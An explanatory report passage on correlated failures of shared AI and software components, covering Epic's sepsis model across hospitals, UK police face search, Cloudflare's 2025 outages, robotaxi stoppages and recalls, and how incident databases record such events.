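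People make overlapping errors too. In a smaller comparison using 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results overlapped even more than those of two AI models. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. A second opinion from another model may therefore be least useful for patients with dark skin, although this conclusion is tentative because it rests on two models and a few hundred photographs.

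These tests used inputs from standard research datasets and did not measure harm to actual users. Connor Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the researchers did not know where customers had deployed the services. The services were tested no later than 2022, so the results are better evidence that rival products can share failures than of how often current products do.

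### One component with different error rates at different sites

A component can fail the same people everywhere and still have different error rates in different places. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on everyone with a certain accent and on nobody else. Its error rate is 5% at a clinic where 5% of patients have the accent and 40% at a clinic where 40% do. It fails on a patient with the accent at both clinics. A study that compares only the clinics' error rates would miss that their failures are linked.

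The best-documented example of one component used at many sites is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the threshold the researchers used, a score of 6, the results were:

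| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gave an alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **Model gave no alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and seven out of eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

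The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

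Part of this gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise way to tell whether and when a patient had sepsis. A supplier's accuracy figure may therefore be correct for the outcome measured and still mislead a hospital that cares about a different one.

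Other sites got different results from the same version. Patel and colleagues obtained AUROCs for nine hospitals in one network, ranging from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.72. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of stays at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and in 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The model may have helped least where sepsis was most common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

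The performance of Epic's other models also often varied widely between sites. Patel and colleagues combined studies of four of these models and found more variation in the results for each than chance could explain. The model that predicts sudden deterioration had an average AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic reported. The model that predicts death, which doctors use to plan end-of-life care, averaged 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic reported. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a supplier's other claims are accurate because one of them is.

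### A pandemic changes the alerts at 24 hospitals

One event can affect many sites at once, even when local results differ. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
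| Sepsis alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the total number of alerts. The total grew by 43%, so many of the alerts must have come from newly admitted patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported receiving too many.

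The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so even a correct warning about a COVID-19 patient could prompt the wrong response. The workload increased across four health systems within weeks because the patients had changed, even though the software had not broken or been updated. The effect varied among the smaller hospitals.

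### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The old version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. The new design addressed this problem. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

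Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Each health system had tuned the model beforehand. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
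|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version also remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. This is good evidence that Epic fixed faults in the first version, and the Michigan results from 2018 and 2019 should not be used to judge the second.

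The sites still differed a great deal. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 without checking its own data could catch far fewer sepsis cases than it expected. At Michigan, even a threshold of 14 missed 40% of cases. With that threshold, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 visits, and about 25 of those would involve sepsis.

These figures leave out some of the most urgent patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without a count, who made up from 10% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30% at Michigan. The same model would be less useful at a hospital that is slow to run blood tests.

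The study does not show whether the alerts save lives. The alerts were live during the test, so they may have prompted doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that counted towards the definition of sepsis. That could make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which suggests this effect was small.

### One model with two accuracy scores

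Two fair tests of the same model at the same hospitals can also give very different impressions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local tuning, and scored its predictions for 31,951 hospital stays in two ways.

| | Each stay counts once | Scores count hour by hour |
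|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Flags that were right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The left-hand column uses the highest score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, it includes only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began, which leaves out earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it includes the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Both choices make the model look better. The right-hand column compares each hour's score with whether the patient developed sepsis within the next eight hours.

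The first score may be reasonable for a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but the second is closer to what nurses experience when they have to respond to each alert. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce this burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because an early false alarm would silence the later alert that mattered. Silencing repeat alerts, a setting the hospital chooses, therefore removed most of the model's remaining value.

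The four health systems with tuned models did better on a similar measure, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuning probably accounts for some of the difference, but the studies also differed in how they defined sepsis and combined the hourly results. At the Boston hospitals, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, who were ten times as likely to develop sepsis. A hospital with many elderly patients can therefore expect worse results than the average.

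### A face search shared by police forces

Each hospital can choose its own threshold for the sepsis model, but UK police forces share a face-recognition search in the Police National Database. The search compares a picture of a suspect with custody photographs and returns possible matches that score above a threshold. The forces share this threshold, so changing it affects suspects across the country. A false match can lead officers to investigate an innocent person.

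The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. One of its measures was the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a possible match. At a low threshold, the rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

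Police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The Guardian reported that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been false, so the drop overstates how many useful leads the police lost. Officers are supposed to check each possible match by eye, but the published error rates cover only the software, so they don't show how many false matches officers catch.

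## Outages, recalls and other case reports

Records of ordinary use show how often a deployed component makes mistakes, but they rarely include failures that affect many products at once. Evidence about these failures comes mainly from companies' own accounts, recall filings and news reports. The most detailed of these trace a fault from its origin to the people it affected, which surveys and laboratory tests cannot do.

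### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. Its Bot Management product includes the bot-scoring model mentioned earlier, and website owners can block requests that the model marks as automated. The model reads a data file that lists "features", the traits it uses to tell bots from people. In November 2025, a database query built a new version of this file every five minutes.

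On 18 November the file grew too large, and websites around the world showed error pages for about three hours. In an account published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) gave this sequence:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of some underlying tables. The change was part of a security improvement.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table with a certain name, but did not specify which database the table was in. It had previously found one set of columns. It now found duplicates in the underlying tables as well.
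3. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features, the most that the bot-scoring software could accept. The model normally used about 60. The limit existed because the software reserved memory in advance to run faster.
4. An automated system copied the oversized file to every machine in the network.
5. The program that carried customers' traffic had no way to handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

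Cloudflare said the file doubled in size. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. Cloudflare did not explain this discrepancy in its account.

The fault was in the query that prepared the model's data and in the code that loaded the result. The model's predictions had not become less accurate, so a test of their accuracy would not have found the fault.

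Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, coincidentally went down too.

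### Two outcomes of one fault

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that carries their traffic, to a new one. The same file crashed the new version but left the old one running. The old version gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot.

| | Customer blocks low scores | Customer doesn't use the scores |
|---|---|---|
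| **New proxy** | Error pages | Error pages |
| **Old proxy** | Many genuine visitors blocked | No effect |

The new proxy's failure did more damage because it also affected customers who had never used the scores. But the old proxy's failure was harder to notice because its customers saw no errors, and a monitor that only counts server errors would have shown nothing wrong. A shop that lost most of its visitors this way might have blamed a slow morning or its own settings.

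The crash also spread to other Cloudflare products. Workers KV, a data store, and Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, both depended on the proxy. Turnstile, a check that separates people from bots, stopped loading. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its dashboard's login page, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not reach the settings they might have used to work around the outage. Cloudflare's email filter continued to process mail, but it lost one source of information about senders and caught spam less accurately.

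### Three hours from fault to repair

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | Errors begin to reach visitors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move Workers KV and Access to the old proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Confident that the feature file is the trigger, they work on restoring an earlier version |
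| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Detecting the problem took minutes, but finding the file responsible took about two more hours. Once engineers had tested a good file, they sent it out through the same fast distribution system that had spread the fault and restored most traffic in six minutes.

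As service recovered, people who had been waiting to log in all tried at once, and the backlog slowed the dashboard again from 14:40 to 15:30.

### Staged rollout

Cloudflare had a second global outage on 5 December 2025, when 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. This time, engineers triggered the outage by changing a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. But Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identified the same weakness in both outages. The company released new program code in stages, with checks at each one, but sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds.

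Cloudflare had planned to finish the main work by the end of March 2026, and reported in May that it was complete. In most cases, configuration changes now go through a staged rollout too. A system called Snapstone packages each change, watches for problems and reverses the release automatically if it finds any. It can handle both data files, like the one involved in November, and control settings, like the one involved in December.

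Suppose a new feature file goes to 1% of traffic for five minutes, then to 10% for another five, then to all of it. If the checks catch a bad file in the first stage, it affects 1% of traffic for five minutes instead of all traffic for three hours. But 90% of traffic gets every good update ten minutes late. With a new file every five minutes, three versions would also be in use at once, which makes faults harder to trace later.

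The effect of a ten-minute delay depends on what the customer is protecting. A newspaper trying to stop programs from copying its archive would hardly notice it, but a ticket seller whose concert sells out in five minutes could lose the whole sale to a new kind of bot before the update arrived. Cloudflare judged that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

Staged releases also expose some customers to changes before others. In Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' programs, changes reach free customers before paying ones. Free customers therefore encounter more faults, but they also get fixes and improvements sooner.

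The checks must also measure the right thing. A check that only counted error pages would have caught the November file within its first stage on the new proxy, but missed it on the old one. A check on the share of requests with a score of zero would have caught it there.

### Choosing how to fail

Some faults will get through, so a product also needs a safe response when a component stops working. It can keep using the last good version (fail stale), let traffic through unchecked (fail open), or block traffic (fail closed). The table gives invented figures for a website that receives 1,000 requests a minute, 300 of them from bots.

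| Response to an unreadable file | Bots let through | People blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (the file is good) | 15 | 7 |
| Fail stale, with an hour-old file | 30 | 7 |
| Fail open | 300 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 700 |

Failing stale is usually best at first, because most bots don't change their behaviour within an hour. But the old file becomes less useful as attackers adapt, and visitors see nothing wrong in the meantime, so a product that fails stale needs an alarm that goes off when its file is too old.

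Cloudflare now uses the last good configuration where it can. If none is available, Bot Management fails open, letting traffic through without the bot check. That makes sense for a shop, which would lose every sale if it blocked everyone, but it gives attackers a reason to try to break the check. A bank might prefer to close its money-transfer page for a few minutes. Cloudflare therefore decided case by case whether its other products should fail open or closed.

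None of these responses helps if the software can read the file but the contents are wrong. If the query had returned 60 features with two of the columns swapped, the file would have loaded normally and the scores would have been bad. Failing stale works only if the software can tell that a file is bad, and checks on size or format catch only some bad files.

The company also wrote a set of programming rules, including a ban on the command that had made the new proxy crash instead of handling the error. AI reviewers check all of its code against these rules and send possible violations to people. This should catch repeats of known mistakes with little effort, but because all teams share the same AI reviewers, a kind of violation they miss in one team's code may be missed in every team's.

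Cloudflare expects that the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is reasonable because the staged rollout and the fallback each address a step in the sequence of events in November. The best test of these changes would be another bad file in real use.

### More than 100 robotaxis stop in Wuhan

Websites can often recover within minutes of a repair. A car that stops on an expressway still has to be moved.

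At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, GDN Online reported. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Several collisions occurred, but police reported no injuries.

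FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeated a Chinese newspaper's account of a passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, and a customer service agent blamed a network fault. Other passengers waited longer, in one case nearly two hours on an elevated road.

Long waits are predictable when many cars stop together. Suppose a company has ten crews and each needs 15 minutes to reach and clear a car. A passenger waits 15 minutes if only one car stops, but the last passenger waits two and a half hours if 100 stop at once. Stopping can therefore be a poor response for a whole fleet, even though it may be the safest one for a single confused car.

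### A cause that nobody has confirmed

Police initially attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", as Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation. In late July, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. Apollo Go still had not disclosed any in early September, according to FintecDaily.

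There are two unofficial explanations. According to a July commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal-risk" response that made them stop where they were. Carscoops (2026) instead cited an unnamed source who said that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. The number of cars also differs, from 80 to 100 in one report to around 200 in the other.

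The lost-connection explanation fits what the customer service agent told the passenger, but the agent may not have known the real cause that night. If the cars did lose their connection, they need to be able to reach a safe place without it. If engineers instead sent a bad command, Baidu needs to send commands out in stages, as Cloudflare now does with its files, so that an order to stop reaches a few cars before the rest.

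Under either explanation, the model that steers the car may have worked correctly, and the fault would lie in the central system that the cars shared. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) made a similar point about dependence on central cloud systems, and called Wuhan the second mass robotaxi failure in a little under four months. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco after a shared event from outside the company, a power cut that put traffic lights out of action.

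### The regulators' response

China's national regulators treated the Wuhan stoppage as a risk to the whole industry. In April, three agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxi services or trials and told local governments to carry out safety reviews. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), another Bloomberg report, the regulators also suspended new permits for cars that drive without human intervention, so companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service closed, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept running their existing services.

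The freeze therefore also applied to companies whose cars had not stopped. This was defensible, because regulators didn't yet know whether other fleets had the same weakness. But a rival's failure can still affect a company that buys from a different supplier.

The industry review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. By August, people could hail Baidu's cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, though users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

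The rules that followed include a draft national standard, completed in June, that requires a driving system to handle a lost connection safely without relying on remote staff. Zhang's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that mandatory rules arrived in early August. Later that month, lawmakers considered a draft road safety law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a car is driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

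The requirement for safe local control directly addresses the failure if lost connections caused it. It would help less if the cause was a mistaken order from headquarters, since a car with a working connection might obey it.

### Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles

Whereas the Wuhan cars stopped when they should have kept moving, robotaxis run by Waymo, an American company owned by Alphabet, drove into closed roadworks in spring 2026.

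*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 13 events in which Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of road. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April passed signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

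The filing gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car could have detected the cones and still driven between them, so a test of cone recognition alone would have missed the error.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Their software could cause them to drive into roadworks, but only when they encountered certain combinations of signs, cones and hazards.

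One software fix could also repair all the vehicles. Waymo started installing it on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Because Waymo owns all the vehicles, it did not have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a dealer, as a conventional carmaker might.

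Waymo's other recalls show the same advantage. On 20 April, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its entire fleet could drive during flood risks, and the restriction reached all 3,791 affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In an earlier case, cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. Every affected car had corrected software by the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

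Restricting where cars drive is much faster than repairing the software, but it reduces the service. Waymo did not begin to resume freeway driving until more than five weeks after the Bay Area events. The restriction after the flood was also temporary, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

Like the language model updates described earlier, a driving update could introduce new errors along with its improvements. If it made cars respond better to cones but worse to parked lorries, every car that received it would have the new fault.

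### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had technical failures within a few days of one another in November 2026. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects their explanations.

| Organisation | Failure | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed | A months-old bug, more traffic and less server capacity |
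| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped nationwide | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | Transactions involving other banks were late | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines | Departures were briefly late | An unspecified technology problem |

Microsoft's services were affected for almost 24 hours, and the FAA reported 12,462 flight cancellations on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Aero Crew News' *FAA Ground Stop, Bank and NSA Outages Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reported that federal officials said the incidents were unrelated and were not cyberattacks. Many people suspected a single attack or a runaway AI system, and the homeland security secretary suggested that AI tools that write and change code might be contributing.

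Data from Downdetector, a website that collects reports of problems, support the officials. More people than usual noticed the failures in the week to 16 November, when Americans sent the site nearly six million reports, the highest weekly total in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

Such a cluster can easily arise by chance. If major outages happen at random at a rate of five every 30 days, a week contains about 1.2 on average. The chance of three or more in a given week is about 11%, so this should happen in roughly six weeks of every year. The calculation treats all major outages as alike, although a nationwide halt to flights is very rare, and it does not explain the size of each failure.

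The organisations may still have been under a common pressure. AI models can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, so institutions are rushing to update old code, and hurried updates cause outages. Walker's sources disagreed about how much this mattered. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering, warned organisations were cutting tests and safeguards. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the incidents had very little in common, and compared them to older failures in which one overloaded part overloads the next.

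The number of major outages was below normal over those 30 days. It should have risen if rushed updates were making outages more common everywhere. A month is too short to rule out a slower trend, but the November failures are weak evidence for one.

### Common cause or coincidence

Failures that happen at the same time can have separate causes, as Cloudflare's engineers learned from their status page. Timing is stronger evidence of a common cause when far more failures coincide than chance would produce. Suppose Wuhan had 1,000 robotaxis and each independently had a 1% chance of stalling on a given evening. About ten would stall on an average evening, and the number would rarely exceed 20. A hundred stopped cars therefore point to a common cause, though nobody has published what it was.

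Investigators also need to find something the failed systems shared and explain how it could have caused the failures. Cloudflare named the file, the limit it exceeded and the code that crashed. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, described the same sequence in its own analysis. In November 2026, by contrast, the organisations named different bugs and different equipment.

Comparing a failed system with similar ones that did not fail can rule out other explanations for the failure. On Cloudflare's old proxy, customers who used the bot scores lost visitors, while customers who ignored the scores had no trouble. Both groups were on the same network that morning, which suggests that the scores caused the losses.

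The repair can also be evidence of what caused a failure. If restoring one file brings thousands of websites back within minutes, that file was almost certainly responsible. Waymo's fix will provide weaker evidence, because Waymo introduced extra remote help and better planning around closures alongside the new software. If its cars stop entering construction zones, any of these changes might be the reason.

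Evidence that failures had separate causes is seldom complete. Nissen (2026), in *Is it AI?*, pointed out that the public had little information while companies withheld details of the November failures. Two of the organisations could have installed the same faulty update without mentioning it. Lists of each affected system's components, with version numbers and the times of recent changes, would show whether the failures shared a cause much more reliably than public statements do.

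Two failures can also have different triggers but share a weakness. Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025 came from unrelated changes, so fixing the bot-scoring file that triggered the first would not have prevented the second. But both changes were deployed across the whole network at once, and in both cases the code that handled them assumed its input would be valid. Investigators who looked only at the triggers would have missed these shared weaknesses.

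### How often such failures happen

A case report proves that a kind of failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, investigators also need to know how many times it could have happened but didn't.

Cloudflare's account allows a rough estimate of how often such outages happen. The company built a feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, so bad files that stop the network must be extremely rare. Yet one was enough to disrupt much of the internet. Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019 and said that no other in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. If such outages occur at a steady average rate, one in about six years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one a year to one in more than 200 years. The changes of May 2026 should have lowered the rate, so the old record is even less useful for predicting future outages.

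The Waymo filing has no count of the construction zones that its cars avoided, so the error rate can't be calculated. Thirteen entries would be a rate of 1.3% if the cars met 1,000 closures, or 0.013% if they met 100,000. Waymo also mentioned "other events" without giving their number, so 13 is a minimum.

Published cases also favour failures that are large, sudden and easy to see. Reporters are much more likely to hear about a row of stopped taxis than about a filter that blocks the same few genuine customers from a thousand shops every day, although the filter may do more harm over a year. Crashes like the one on Cloudflare's new proxy will therefore be better represented than silent errors like the zero scores on the old one.

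Disclosure rules also affect which failures become public. Waymo's faults are public partly because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, while the cause of the Wuhan stoppage remained unpublished after five months. A reader who counted detailed reports could wrongly conclude that the more open company or country had the less reliable systems. Counts also depend on what is treated as a single incident. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the Wuhan stoppage as one incident, although it involved at least 100 cars.

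## Incident databases and sector-wide risk assessments

Incident databases put many failures into a common format so that researchers can look for patterns. Regulators and insurers also have to consider failures that have not happened yet, such as a fault that reaches most of a country's banks. Researchers, regulators and insurers all have difficulty because few records show which products share a component or how often people use that component.

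### How two databases record events

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near harm involving AI. Its creators were inspired by the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a standard identifier. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. An undated AI Incident Database presentation lists 6,173 reports, which would mean about 1,500 incidents at the same ratio.

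Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs them to save each news story, court filing or recall notice as a report, then attach it to an existing incident or create a new one. They can create a new incident only if there is adequate evidence that an identifiable AI system helped cause a specific event involving harm or near harm. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They also tag the developer, the organisation or person using the system, those harmed and the systems involved.

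The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic alternative called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into events. The monitor examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
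3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, summary and labels from three of the articles.
5. The same model compares the new event with the ten most similar existing entries and merges any that match.

The monitor is also a chain of narrow components, and all its language models come from OpenAI. If the small model regularly misclassified reports of wrongly frozen bank accounts as ordinary business news, those reports would never reach the larger model. The monitor would undercount that harm until someone noticed and changed the small model.

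The OECD says in one part of its description that the monitor adds about 10 entries a day, and in another part that it adds about 30. That is roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year, so even the monitor's rate of growth is unclear.

### A hundred cars, one incident

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both list the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage as one incident, although it involved at least 100 cars. When a lawsuit or an investigator's findings follow an incident, editors of the AI Incident Database attach them to the original entry. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

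Suppose 100 newspapers cover a similar stoppage, 97 of them within four days and the other three when investigators publish their findings months later. The AI Incident Database would record one incident with 100 reports. The OECD monitor could record two incidents, or as many as four if it didn't group the late articles together.

Counting a shared failure as one incident is sensible, but it makes incident counts a poor measure of correlated failure. In the earlier example, 100 products each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently and each failure gets its own entry, a database would gain about 365 incidents a year. If one shared component always stops all of them together, the database would gain only about four, even though each product fails just as often.

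Counting every affected person or car separately would show the scale better, but editors could not keep up. A face-recognition gate that misidentified one traveller an hour would generate 8,760 incidents a year. Atherton and McGregor therefore allow editors to record a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Adding the number of affected products and people to each entry would help more, because researchers could then total them.

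The labels can also be misleading. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* has an AI-generated label listing "Recognition/object detection" as one of the system's tasks. Robotaxis recognise objects, but nobody has confirmed that recognition failed in Wuhan, and both unofficial explanations involve Baidu's central systems. A researcher who used this label to count recognition failures would probably include Wuhan by mistake.

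Many shared failures never enter the AI Incident Database. Its rules normally exclude routine downtime, so an hour's outage of a model used in thousands of products counts only if someone documents meaningful consequences. They also normally exclude near misses in which the system's own safeguard prevented the harm, such as when a product rejects a bad data file and keeps using the last good one. The database classifies studies that find a pattern without identifying particular events as "issues" rather than incidents. This category would probably include the evidence that one vendor's hiring models repeatedly reject the same applicants.

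News coverage also affects the trends. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's data into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall while its incidents increase. If coverage of health incidents grew from 100 of 1,000 articles to 150 of 3,000, their share would halve.

### Records that companies must file

Compulsory reports depend less on what journalists notice. In the United States, a vehicle recall filing describes the defect and gives the number of vehicles that may have it, as Waymo's filings did. This helps trace a shared fault, but the vehicle count does not show how many journeys exposed people to it.

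Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. These reports identify the company and vehicle but do not give the total distance the company's fleet drove, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from them alone. Several companies can report the same crash, so researchers have to remove duplicates before counting.

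Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. A wrong prediction can be harder to recognise than a broken machine. If software and a doctor both miss bleeding on a brain scan, the hospital may treat the case as the doctor's error and never report the software.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will provide another source of data by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Either way, the requirement is too new to have produced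 a long record.

| Record | Does it name a shared component? | Does it show how much people used the system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Sometimes, if a source names it | No |
| OECD monitor | Only if the news summary does | No |
| US vehicle recalls | Often, because filings describe the defect | Number of vehicles, but not journeys |
| US automated-driving crash reports | The driving system, but seldom its parts | No |
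| US medical device reports | The device, but seldom its parts | No |
| US medical device recalls | The device, and sometimes the faulty part | Number of units recalled, but not uses |
| EU serious-incident reports | The high-risk system, but not necessarily its suppliers | The Act does not require it |

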